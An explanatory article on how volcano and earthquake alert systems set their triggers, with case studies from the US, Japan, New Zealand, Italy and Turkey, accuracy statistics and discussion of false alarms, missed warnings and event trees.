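The colours began in Alaska, during the eruption of Redoubt in 1989 and 1990. Fearnley (2011), in *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, quotes a scientist who presented a draft to perhaps 30 specialists. They expanded it into a six-by-six matrix to satisfy everyone, but after the meeting the Alaskan observatory went back to four colours. After earthquakes at Akutan volcano in 1996, the observatory added forecasts to the colours, with red meaning that it expected a major explosive eruption within 24 hours. It soon dropped the forecasts. Fearnley suggests that they implied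 more accuracy than volcanologists could usually achieve, which is close to what the Pinatubo team concluded about its own time windows.

By the late 1990s, observatories in Alaska, the Cascade Range and Long Valley, California, were using three different scales. This was awkward in California, where officials knew the Long Valley scale but some volcanoes came under the Cascade one. Yellowstone's observatory, founded in 2001, had to choose a scale. Emergency managers near two volcanoes in Washington State asked for the National Weather Service's flood terms, and the aviation industry wanted Alaska's colour-coded scale used everywhere. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the federal government also pushed its agencies towards common emergency terms and procedures. USGS replaced the local scales with one standard in 2006, and Fearnley attributes the change mainly to these demands from users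 and government.

In 2007 and 2008, Fearnley interviewed staff at all five US observatories and at federal agencies that used the alerts. Most USGS staff thought the new scale worked well. It was easy to use, it let scientists help at another observatory during a crisis without learning a new system, and it gave reporters and federal agencies the same terms everywhere.

The losses were mostly local, because observatories could no longer fit the scale to their own hazards. Hawaii therefore used a separate alert for sulphur dioxide gas, and Long Valley could have used one for carbon dioxide. Some levels had two meanings, and people in different regions interpreted the same word differently. Observatories had almost never set the ground alert level and the aviation colour code at different levels, which weakened the case for having both.

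Observatories also applied the standard scale inconsistently. One senior scientist in Alaska, discussing whether they were consistent, said "the answer is we are not". Scientists considered who was at risk as well as what the volcano was doing, and who is at risk varies by place. Fearnley could find no good measure of whether the new scale had made warnings more effective, so the argument for it is based on convenience and clarity. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, describe staff using the scale alongside reports and maps, as well as meetings and telephone calls in which officials can ask what a level means for them.

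### Japan's instructions and the Ontake eruption

Japan names volcanic alert Levels 2 to 5 after the action people should take. The Japan National Tourism Organization's *Volcanic Warning / Eruption Alert* lists them as "Do not approach the crater" (Level 2), "Do not approach the volcano" (Level 3), evacuation of the elderly and others (Level 4), and "Evacuate" (Level 5). Councils of local officials, forecasters and volcanologists agree on the danger areas and evacuation plans for each volcano in advance. The Japan Meteorological Agency raised Mount Aso from Level 2 to Level 3 on August 14, 2026, after volcanic tremor strengthened and gas emissions grew rapidly. According to Jiji Press' *Volcanic Alert for Mount Aso in Kumamoto Raised to Level 3* (2026), the change banned entry to the mountain.

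In many countries volcanologists decide each change of level, but in Japan the agency's monitoring officials apply criteria written beforehand. Takagi and Yamasato explain how the agency chooses these criteria in *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and the busiest day before each eruption had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency would set the trigger for Level 2 at 30 a day, which would have been reached before all three eruptions. If the volcano also once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the agency would keep the trigger at 30 and accept that it can produce a false alarm.

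About half of the volcanoes with alert levels have no observed eruption. For some of these, the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano. For others, it sets the trigger at the most abnormal reading on record. For example, if the most earthquakes recorded in a day is 100, the trigger is 100 earthquakes a day. Reaching that trigger means the activity is unusual for that volcano, but nobody knows how much unrest would precede an eruption there.

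Even a volcano with a known eruption can behave differently the next time. Before Ontake erupted in September 2014, its warning signs were weaker than those before its previous eruption, in 2007, so the agency left it at Level 1. Restrictions near the crater start only at Level 2, so hikers were free to go to the summit. The eruption killed 63 people. The Japanese name for Level 1 at the time meant "normal", which Iwate Prefecture's *Translations of advisories and warnings* renders in English as "Safe levels". A hiker could easily take the label to mean that the volcano was safe, when the agency had only failed to find strong evidence of danger.

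The Japan Meteorological Agency then re-examined the criteria for every volcano and began publishing the revised versions in 2016. The keyword for Level 1 is now "Potential for increased activity", according to the official table that the travel site MATCHA reproduces, although residents still don't need to take any action at that level. The agency also issues Eruption Notices for climbers when a volcano erupts after a quiet period, as its *Volcanic Information for Mountaineers* explains. These notices can reach people before the agency has changed the alert level, but only once the eruption has begun.

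### New Zealand's descriptions and the Whakaari eruption

New Zealand's scale is the most strictly descriptive of the four. GeoNet, the country's hazard monitoring service, lists Levels 1 and 2 as minor and "moderate to heightened" unrest, and Levels 3, 4 and 5 as minor, moderate and major eruptions. No level indicates that an eruption is imminent. GeoNet adds that an eruption may occur at any level, and that the levels may not change in sequence.

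Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano 50 kilometres offshore where guided tours used to be popular. On November 18, 2019, duty volcanologist Michael Rosenberg announced in *Whakaari/White Island* (2019) that GeoNet was raising the volcano's alert level to 2. Sulphur dioxide output had increased over several weeks, volcanic tremor had gone from weak to moderate, and the crater lake had been rising since August. Earthquake numbers and ground movement had not changed significantly. Rosenberg judged the readings just above the range for minor unrest and wrote that the volcano might be entering a period when eruptions were more likely than normal. He also warned that steam, gas, mud and rocks could erupt with little or no notice.

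Level 2 did not require the island to close, and tours continued. Three weeks later, on December 9, Whakaari erupted while visitors and guides were on it. Twenty-two people died and many others were severely injured, according to 1News' *Whakaari/White Island's volcanic alert level raised* (2025).

GeoNet assessed the volcano much better than the Japanese agency assessed Ontake. It noticed the unrest, raised the level and described roughly the kind of eruption that followed. But the level did not require anyone to act, and a tour operator who looked only at the number would have learned that unrest was "moderate to heightened", which could describe a volcano for months at a time.

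A few days later, GeoNet lowered the alert level to 2 on the same day that volcanologists put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50–60%, as The Business Standard reported in *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts*. Level 2 was correct because the scale describes only current activity, and the higher levels require an eruption in progress. But the probability was more than ten times the few percent at which an alert at Whakaari would break even on the costs in the previous section, so treating the lower level as a stand-down would have been a serious mistake.

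A forecast could fill this gap. In 2020, University of Auckland scientists announced a system that they said could have given 16 hours' warning of the fatal eruption (Scoop, *Eruption Alert System Would Have Given 16 Hours' Warning At Whakaari*). This is weaker evidence than a warning issued beforehand, because they already knew what the system had to detect. GNS Science, the institute that runs GeoNet, kept the scale descriptive and still states that a level is not a forecast (GNS Science, 2024).

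However, GeoNet has begun to use the alert level to show that it lacks information. Nobody had serviced the instruments on Whakaari since the eruption, and they slowly failed. In September 2022, GeoNet raised the level to 2 because it had lost real-time data (*What is happening at Whakaari/White Island*, GeoNet, 2022). It had noticed no increase in activity, but between monitoring flights it could no longer tell Level 1 from Level 2. GeoNet will keep the volcano at Level 2 or higher until instruments are working on the island again, according to Eastern Bay App's *A new eruptive episode at Whakaari/White Island*. 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* reports the same policy when observed activity was generally low.

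This is in effect a precautionary trigger, because GeoNet assumes the higher level until it can rule that level out. But Level 2 can now mean either heightened unrest or broken instruments, and people can't tell which from the number alone. The United States avoids that confusion by leaving unmonitored volcanoes without a level, though that leaves officials with no default to act on.

### How often the level rose before an eruption

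Takagi and Yamasato compare Japan's results with an international survey by Winson and colleagues (2014), who checked alert levels against 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They had begun with 291 eruptions in 17 countries, and kept those for which an alert scale was already in place and the record was continuous. For each eruption they traced the level from 30 days before the start until the end:

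| What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: it did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late: it first rose after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Premature: it rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost: it rose beforehand, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Timely: it rose in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" alerts as appropriate, which gives 38 of 194 eruptions, or just under 20%. They call this figure disconcertingly low. (The paper's text gives 76 missed eruptions, but the categories add up to 194 only if that number is 75.)

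The paper also reports a much better result, with 55% of alerts counted as appropriate. This count includes alerts that observatories raised and later lowered without an eruption in the next 30 days, which made up 33% of all alerts. The paper does not give their number, but we can work it out. Observatories raised the level at some point for 119 of the 194 eruptions. Those 119 are the other 67% of alerts, so about 59 alerts had no eruption. Adding these to the 38 gives 97 appropriate alerts out of 178, or 55%.

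That calculation excludes the 75 missed eruptions because they had no alert. Including them in the denominator lowers the share to 97 out of 253, or 38%.

Even the 38% figure depends on counting every alert without an eruption as correct. Winson and colleagues read the reports from these episodes and found that the alerts matched the state of the volcano, which is a fair test of a scale that describes unrest. But an official deciding whether to evacuate needs to know how often an eruption follows an alert. Excluding late and premature alerts, 38 came before an eruption and 59 did not, a false alarm ratio of about 61%. Nobody can calculate the false alarm rate, because there is no count of the episodes of unrest in which observatories did not change the alert level.

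The survey's main advice is to raise alert levels more freely, because missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. That comparison favours the advice too much, because it leaves out the 59 alerts without an eruption, which include most of the alerts an official would regard as false. Adding them gives a fairer comparison of 151 to 64. This still suggests that observatories were too slow, but how much faster they should have been depends on the harm each kind of error causes, which the survey did not measure.

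Many of the failures involved small eruptions. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 scored 2 or less on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which ranks eruptions by size. Observatories missed 42% of these and issued timely alerts for only 3%. They missed 26% of the eruptions that scored 3 and issued timely alerts for 12%. Only six eruptions were larger, too few to show a pattern. A small steam explosion may give no detectable sign beforehand, but small eruptions can still kill people near the vent, as they did at Ontake and Whakaari.

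Alert accuracy also varied with the type of volcano. Open-vent volcanoes erupt often and release gas continuously, while closed-vent volcanoes can be dormant for decades or centuries. Observatories missed 43% of eruptions at open vents and 22% at closed ones, probably because magma has to break rock to escape from a closed vent, which causes stronger unrest. But the magma often stops before reaching the surface, and 42% of alerts at closed vents ended without an eruption, compared with 28% at open vents.

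More instruments seem to reduce both missed warnings and false alarms. With a basic network of one or two nearby seismometers, 14% of eruptions had a timely or almost timely alert. With three or four nearby seismometers plus GPS and gas measurements, the share was 43%. Alerts without an eruption made up 72% of all alerts at volcanoes with no ground instruments, and 33% at the four volcanoes with the densest networks. Better data should have this effect, because they allow more hits at any given rate of false alarms. The evidence is not very firm, though, because the survey classified eruptions by each volcano's most recent network, even when the eruption happened years earlier.

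Volcano alerts improved after about 2003, and from 2005 observatories issued roughly one or more alerts per eruption. Better instruments may explain this, or scientists may have become more willing to issue an alert before they were sure.

Observatories sometimes kept alert levels low deliberately. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, the observatory did not issue the highest alert level while ash columns rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because there was little risk to people on the ground. It waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse, so that evacuations would match the danger. The survey could count a decision like this as a failure to warn, even though the scientists understood the volcano well.

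The scoring can also be too lenient. Under the survey's rules, the 2019 Whakaari eruption would count as a success because GeoNet raised the level 21 days beforehand and kept it there. The percentages measure whether a level changed in time, not whether anyone left the area.

### Japan's record since 2007

Takagi and Yamasato scored Japan's warnings during 69 periods of unrest at 18 volcanoes from December 2007 to March 2025. They checked whether the agency had raised the level above 1 before an eruption. It had done so in 14 of 24 eruptive periods (58%) and missed the other 10. Of its 59 warnings, 45 (76%) were false alarms.

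They summarise this with a threat score, which divides hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. The score is 14/69, or 0.20, which they call consistent with the 19% in the international survey. The match is a coincidence, because the 19% is a share of eruptions and does not count false alarms. The comparable share for Japan is 58%, and the international threat score is 38/253, or 0.15. Japan did better on both measures, although the comparison is rough because one Japanese period of unrest can include several eruptions.

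The score falls to 0.14 when Takagi and Yamasato count days instead of warnings. At Sakurajima, which erupts constantly, 3,761 of 6,331 days were hits, compared with only 6 of 3,933 at Satsuma-Iojima. The agency is cautious about lowering alert levels at volcanoes that seldom erupt, and Takagi and Yamasato acknowledge that it may wait too long. A count of warnings doesn't reflect such delays, since a warning that lasts for years counts the same as one that lasts a week.

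Asama, one of Japan's best-studied volcanoes, shows how hard it is to repair a trigger after a miss. Between 2000 and 2018 it had five episodes of typical unrest, with swelling ground, more earthquakes and more gas, and eruptions accompanied all five. In August 2019 it erupted twice without any of the usual signs, the first time at Level 1. Scientists later found that low-frequency earthquakes had dropped from about 30 a day to between 0 and 6 in the five days before the first eruption, while higher-frequency ones had increased. The crater floor had also cooled. Something had probably blocked the volcano's conduit, so less hot gas reached the surface and pressure built up below. A trigger based only on rising activity could not have caught this.

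The agency added a rule for blocked conduits in 2024. It requires a sudden fall in low-frequency earthquakes, a sudden rise in higher-frequency ones, and an average of at least 25 low-frequency earthquakes a day over the previous 30 days. On the 2019 data, it would have raised the level 75 hours before the first eruption. The earthquakes before the second eruption did not meet all three conditions, and the rule would have covered it only because the level would have stayed at 2 for another 30 days. Takagi and Yamasato found the cut-offs for the sudden changes by trial and error on the same two eruptions, so only future unrest at Asama can test the rule.

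## Earthquake alerts: seconds of warning and weeks of raised risk

Volcanologists usually have hours or days to discuss a change of alert level. An earthquake early warning has to go out within seconds, so software compares a forecast of the shaking with a threshold that people chose in advance, and nobody checks the alert until afterwards. Seismologists have more time when one earthquake raises the chance of a larger one over the following days, but the decision is difficult because the raised chance is still very small.

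### What the first seconds of an earthquake reveal

ShakeAlert's software uses the primary waves to estimate where an earthquake began and how large it is. It then forecasts the shaking at places the damaging waves have not yet reached and publishes an alert if the forecast meets preset criteria, according to the USGS plan to extend the system to Alaska. The forecast uses Modified Mercalli Intensity (MMI), which measures how strong the shaking is at a given place. An earthquake has one magnitude, but its intensity generally falls with distance. Shaking at MMI 3 feels like a passing truck, and slight damage begins at about MMI 6.

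Angie Lux of Berkeley's Seismology Lab says the alert system can send a first alert after only about one second of data and uses up to four seconds (quoted in Russell, 2026, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*).

A little more data can greatly change an earthquake estimate, as a false alert in Sichuan, China, showed on August 24, 2026. Five seconds after an earthquake began near Yibin, a Chengdu laboratory called the Institute of Care-life estimated its magnitude at 7.7 and alerted its users, many of whom panicked. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), the estimate fell to 6.4 at the sixth second and 3.7 at the seventh, then settled at 3.9. China's national network later measured the magnitude at 4.7, and a 7.7 earthquake releases about 30,000 times as much energy as that.

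Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the panic, but that delay would nearly double the area that gets no warning, which is where the shaking is strongest. Damaging waves travel about 12 miles in five seconds, so an alert sent then can help only people farther away. At seven seconds, the distance is about 17 miles.

Large earthquakes are even harder to warn about because they take time to become large. A rupture spreads along a fault at roughly two miles per second, and seismologists cannot reliably tell from its first seconds where it will stop. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculated how much warning an ideal system with no delays could give if nobody can predict the final magnitude. Only a very close or very large earthquake causes strong shaking. The damaging waves from a close earthquake arrive almost at once, and the system cannot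 forecast strong shaking from a distant one until the rupture has grown. People who want alerts only for strong shaking therefore get short warnings or none, while people who accept alerts for weak shaking get longer and more reliable ones.

### Why a low trigger suits cheap responses

Even a perfect estimate of an earthquake's size and location gives only a rough forecast of the shaking at any one building. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2017) puts the standard deviation of actual shaking around the forecast at a factor of two. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a place where the forecast equals the damaging level has a 50% chance of damaging shaking. The chance is 16% where the forecast is half that level, and about 2% where it is a quarter.

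Someone who acts only when damaging shaking is forecast will therefore miss many damaging earthquakes. *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019) found that correct alerts would not be the most common outcome for this person, even if the system got the magnitude and location right. Missed events would outnumber false alarms, because many more places have forecasts somewhat below the damaging level than above it.

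They advise setting the trigger far below the damaging level if a false alarm does little harm. Under the break-even rule, a person for whom a precaution is worthwhile at a 2% chance of damaging shaking should accept alerts at about a quarter of the damaging level. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a user who wants an excellent chance of a warning before two damaging earthquakes in a decade should expect about four false alarms in that time, a false alarm ratio of two-thirds.

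Many useful responses disrupt so little that people can take them even when the forecast is for weaker shaking. Men-Andrin Meier, one of Minson's co-authors, told USGS that people could take cover, put down saws or chemicals, and back away from warehouse racks, and that operators could slow trains. The operators of a factory that loses a day's output whenever it shuts down would want to act only on forecasts of strong shaking, which tend to come late.

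Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom looked for the best alert triggers using 143 earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 to 7.3. The best triggers were below the target level of shaking. They produced as many correct alerts as possible and gave the longest warnings. They also produced "precautionary alerts", which go to people who then feel less shaking than the target level, but most of these went to places likely to feel at least some shaking.

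ShakeAlert's current triggers depend on how the alert reaches a phone, according to USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning on Your Cell Phone* (2026):

| Delivery channel | Minimum magnitude | Minimum forecast shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | MMI 4 (light) |
| iPhone operating system | 4.5 | MMI 4 (light) |
| Android operating system | 4.5 | MMI 3 (weak) |
| MyShake app | 4.5 | MMI 3 (weak) |

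On June 24, 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Redwood Valley in northern California set off all of them. At least 657,000 people received an alert from MyShake alone, and Robert de Groot of USGS expected the total to be well over a million. Many recipients were in the San Francisco Bay Area and felt nothing. De Groot told Russell that the system had "performed exactly as designed", and he considers such alerts good practice for a major earthquake. An Oakland resident who felt nothing could still reasonably call it a false alarm, because residents care about shaking at home.

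### The Nevada earthquake that never happened

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to drop and hold on to something sturdy. A USGS geophysicist said it was probably the agency's first report of a completely non-existent earthquake, according to KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*.

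ShakeAlert needs data from at least four sensors before it issues an alert (Fox 10 Phoenix, *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*, 2025). For the deleted Nevada quake, it had data from five. USGS (2026) found that three stations had produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, had picked up local noise. Requiring four sensors is good protection if sensors fail independently, but here one communications problem affected three of them, so three separate faults were enough to meet the requirement.

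Staff who monitor the system around the clock recognised the mistake and removed the earthquake from the USGS website. They could not have stopped the alert from going out without delaying every real one. Within about a week, California lawmakers were demanding an explanation (Graff, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, 2025).

In January USGS said it was changing how the software recognises false triggers while keeping alerts extremely fast. Any change must first pass a test on recordings of about 200 past earthquakes, simulated large earthquakes and examples of noise. It must then run on live data for at least two weeks without sending alerts to the public. This testing delays fixes but makes it less likely that a fix for false alarms will cause missed earthquakes.

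Japan's system failed more dramatically on October 16, 2026, when it warned of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, larger than any recorded. The authorities withdrew the alert after eight minutes, according to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026). News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* reports that two separate malfunctions caused the alert and that the agency completed repairs by November 17.

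Some errors are more predictable because they are concentrated in one area. About 70% of ShakeAlert's false and missed alerts in California come from around the Mendocino Triple Junction, off the northern coast, according to Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026). Few sensors are near offshore earthquakes, so researchers are testing whether fibre-optic cables on the seabed can detect these earthquakes. A single statewide error rate would be too high for Los Angeles and too low for the area around Mendocino.

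### Android's missed warning in Turkey

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts detects earthquakes with the motion sensors in ordinary phones, so it can reach countries without a national system, such as Venezuela (Boone and Rodriguez, *What to know about earthquake early warning systems*, 2026). It sends a "Take Action" alert for strong shaking, filling the screen and sounding loudly even on a silenced phone, and a much quieter "Be Aware" notification for light shaking.

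A magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Turkey at 4:17 a.m. on February 6, 2023. It and a magnitude 7.5 earthquake later that day killed more than 55,000 people. The system detected the first earthquake but initially estimated its magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. It sent only 469 Take Action alerts, which are loud. About half a million people received a Be Aware alert, which would not have woken someone whose phone was on "do not disturb". BBC News reported in 2025 that about ten million people could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds' warning. The system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts for the second earthquake.

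This was a missed event for nearly everyone in danger because the system chose the wrong one of its two alert levels, yet a count of detections alone would record it as a success. Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and ran it on the data from the first earthquake, and the new version produced ten million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. As with the rule for Asama, only future events can test the revised algorithm.

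The same underlying problem affects other systems, including ShakeAlert, whose fastest algorithm has trouble distinguishing between the sizes of earthquakes above about magnitude 7.0. In 2024 its operators added a method that uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, which gives better magnitude estimates for very large earthquakes.

The Nevada mistake was obvious within minutes to everyone who received the alert, but the Turkish figures became public more than two years after the earthquake. People who get no warning are unlikely to know that they should have received one, so they have no reason to complain about the trigger. An operator that relies on complaints to adjust its system will therefore hear mostly about false alarms and may raise the trigger too far.

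### How a foreshock changes the odds

Seismologists can't tell a foreshock from any other earthquake until a larger one follows. In California, USGS estimates that about 6% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within three days. Most of those are only slightly larger, because earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude.

Suppose a fault has a magnitude 7 earthquake about once every 200 years. The chance of one in any three days is then about 0.004%. If a magnitude 6 earthquake strikes nearby, there is a 6% chance of a larger one within three days, and about a tenth of those larger earthquakes would reach magnitude 7. The chance of a magnitude 7 is now about 0.6%, roughly 150 times the usual chance, but there is still a more than 99% chance that it will not happen in those three days.

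Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) described this problem in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of an international commission that the Italian government set up after the L'Aquila disaster. They found that short-term estimates of the probability of a large earthquake from statistical models can rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000 but seldom exceed a few percent. They found no reliable method for making predictions with high confidence. They mainly recommended that an agency regularly update and publish these low probabilities, a practice called operational earthquake forecasting. They also wanted governments to agree in advance which actions to take at which probabilities.

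### The reassurance at L'Aquila

By the end of March 2009, small earthquakes had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, for months. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas, a method that lacked reliable evidence. After a magnitude 4.1 earthquake on March 30, Italy's Civil Protection Department called its scientific advisers to a meeting in the city the next day.

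Before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists considered the situation favourable because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. He agreed that residents could relax with a glass of wine. This reassurance was wrong because small earthquakes release far too little energy to make a fault safe, and a swarm makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely. At the meeting, the scientists judged a large earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule it out. They did not publicly correct De Bernardinis.

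A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6, hours after two noticeable tremors, and killed 309 people. Many local families traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but relatives of some victims testified that the reassurance had persuaded them to stay inside.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge accepted that they could not have predicted the earthquake but held that their assessment of the risk had been superficial and had contributed to 29 of the deaths. Many reports nevertheless described the verdict as punishing scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists. It attributed the reassurance to De Bernardinis and reduced his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that decision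 a year later.

The officials would have been right not to evacuate the city. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *Are short-term evacuations warranted?*, combined earthquake probabilities for L'Aquila with the costs of moving people and found that evacuation would rarely be worthwhile. They suggested concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. But a family could spend a night in the car with little trouble, and some residents would have done so without an official order. De Bernardinis's mistake was to discourage an easy precaution because a drastic one was unjustified. He was also improvising, since the department had no agreed wording for a risk that was well above normal but still low.

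### Parkfield's 72-hour alerts

USGS had already tried to agree on the wording and the response in advance at Parkfield, a tiny settlement on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of about one every 22 years. In 1985 USGS announced that the next would probably come before 1993. Scientists covered the area with instruments and drew up lettered alert levels based on the probability that the expected earthquake would occur within 72 hours.

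At the lower levels, the main response was for scientists to pay closer attention. Level A required a probability of at least 37%, and USGS would then warn the state government, which would alert local officials and the public. The levels were true triggers because each had a stated probability and a set response. An alert expired after 72 hours unless something new happened.

In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake led to the first Level A alert. The state passed on the warning, but the larger earthquake did not occur in the next three days. With a 37% chance of the larger earthquake, nearly two in three such alerts should be false alarms, so this one did not show that the figure was wrong.

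The expected earthquake finally struck on September 28, 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had each followed a magnitude 5.1 foreshock by 17 minutes, but this one had no foreshock. The instruments recorded no clear warning sign, so the earthquake was missed even though the area was one of the most closely monitored in the world.

The 37% also depended on how often scientists expected the main earthquake. The chance that a moderate earthquake is a foreshock is the rate of foreshocks divided by the combined rate of foreshocks and similar ordinary earthquakes. As a rough illustration, suppose that main earthquakes come every 22 years and half of them have a foreshock. A 37% chance then implies a similar ordinary earthquake about every 26 years. If main earthquakes instead come every 38 years, the length of the interval that ended in 2004, the chance falls to about 25%.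 The alert scheme gave everyone a clear number and a clear plan, but the number could still be wrong if the assumed rate of main earthquakes was wrong.

### Japan's rule for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough is a plate boundary off Japan's southern coast. Komiya writes in *What is Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake advisory?* that a giant earthquake there could kill hundreds of thousands of people. News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time* reports that the government puts the probability of one within 30 years at about 60% to 90% or higher. If the risk is constant over that period, this is about 0.06% to 0.15% a week.

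When something unusual happens along the trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency first announces that it is investigating. A panel of experts then meets, and the agency publishes one of three results, as Osaka City's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information* explains:

| Notice | Main criteria | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Under investigation | Earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more in or near the expected source area, or unusual slow slip between the plates | No specific action; wait for the result |
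| Megathrust Earthquake Attention (the advisory) | Magnitude 7 or more, or clear evidence of unusual slow slip | Normal life, with supplies checked and readiness to evacuate |
| Megathrust Earthquake Alert | Magnitude 8 or more on the plate boundary | Advance evacuation in some areas |
| Investigation ended | Neither set of criteria met | Ordinary preparedness |

The advisory also covers earthquakes up to about 50 kilometres beyond the trench, according to the Cabinet Office. Officials ask people to evacuate only under the higher notice, when the danger is much greater. In the government's count of past earthquakes worldwide, about 7% of those of magnitude 8 or more were followed by another of that size nearby within a week. Even under the higher notice, officials ask only some places to evacuate in advance, mainly those where people could not escape a tsunami in time.

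The agency issued its first Nankai advisory on August 8, 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The agency said the chance of a major earthquake was higher than usual, but that this did not mean one would occur within a specific time (The Japan Times, 2024). Officials put the odds for the following week at about one in several hundred, several times the normal level.

The official advice was easy to follow, but some responses were disruptive. A railway company slowed bullet trains on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip to Central Asia, and shoppers bought up bottled water. The resort of Shirahama, in Wakayama Prefecture, closed its beaches during the peak holiday season, and its hotels lost bookings. The advisory ended after a week without a giant earthquake.

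Japan had fixed the criteria for issuing the advisory much more precisely than the response to it. The advice to "carry on with normal life" left mayors to decide whether to open beaches that a tsunami could reach within minutes. In July 2025 the government decided to revise its guidelines for residents and businesses because of this confusion, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025). Closing a beach may be sensible where escape is difficult, but officials could have decided this for each beach before the advisory.

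A fixed criterion also treats nearly identical earthquakes differently. On January 13, 2025, an earthquake with a preliminary magnitude of 6.9 struck off Kyushu. Asia Business Daily's *Fear of Nankai Earthquake... Magnitude 6.9 Earthquake off Kyushu Coast, Japan* reports that the panel met late that night and found no need for special measures. The danger does not jump at magnitude 7, so the different response to the magnitude 7.1 earthquake the previous August could seem arbitrary. However, the fixed criterion meant the panel did not have to weigh lost hotel bookings against the risk of a tsunami in a late-night meeting.

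The similar rule for Japan's northern coast led to advisories in December 2025 and April 2026. The second covered 182 municipalities, from Hokkaido to Chiba, according to *Earthquake Advisory*. For the Nankai Trough, the panel also reviews the evidence every month, even when there has been no large earthquake. In its August 2026 review, the Japan Meteorological Agency (2026) reported no particular change suggesting that a large earthquake had become more likely than usual. Because these statements are routine, residents have less reason to take any one of them as special reassurance.

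Officials can still overstate a finding. After an earthquake in Aichi Prefecture injured 24 people on November 8, 2026, the panel again found no sign of a raised probability. Its chairman, Naoshi Hirata, said the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake", in News On Japan's translation. This claim is stronger than the finding supports and resembles the reassurance at L'Aquila. Hirata immediately added that a Nankai earthquake could still happen and urged everyone to prepare.

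### What a one-week limit leaves out

Japan ended the April 2026 advisory on schedule, at 5 p.m. on April 27, as *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* reports. Officials did not need evidence that the fault had become safe. With a fixed end date, they can end an advisory without claiming that the danger has passed, and families and businesses know how long to stay ready.

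The one-week length reflects how long people can stay alert, as the Cabinet Office acknowledges, but it also fits how the risk declines. After an earthquake, the rate of further earthquakes falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so the danger on the seventh day is about a seventh of that on the first. The April advisory began a little over two and a half hours after the earthquake and, if the risk followed this pattern, covered about three-quarters of the raised risk that remained in the first four weeks. Covering the last quarter would have taken three more weeks and quadrupled the total effort.

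In 1854 two giant earthquakes struck neighbouring parts of the Nankai Trough about 30 hours apart, so a one-week advisory issued after the first would still have been in force for the second. But the trough's earthquakes of December 1944 and December 1946 were two years apart, so the same advisory would have ended long before the second.

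## How ambiguous unrest becomes a decision to evacuate

Japan can end an earthquake advisory on a fixed date because the danger after an earthquake fades in a fairly regular way. But volcanic unrest can lead to an eruption within days, stop, or continue for decades, and the early signs may look the same in each case. Scientists have to estimate from those signs what the volcano might do and who could be harmed, and someone with the authority to order an evacuation has to act on the estimate.

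### Multiplying through an event tree

An event tree divides the path from unrest to harm into steps. Each step has a conditional probability, which is its chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the whole sequence. Newhall and Hoblitt (2002), in *Constructing event trees for volcanic crises*, worked through an invented volcano that has just become restless, with a town 10 kilometres north of its summit. One path through their tree is a moderately large eruption, scoring 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index:

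| Step | Basis for the estimate | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volcano is restless | Already observed | 1 | 1 |
| Magma is causing the unrest | Shallow earthquake swarms, which suggest magma but don't prove it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The magma erupts | Eight eruptions and eight harmless episodes in 400 years | 0.5 | 0.25 |
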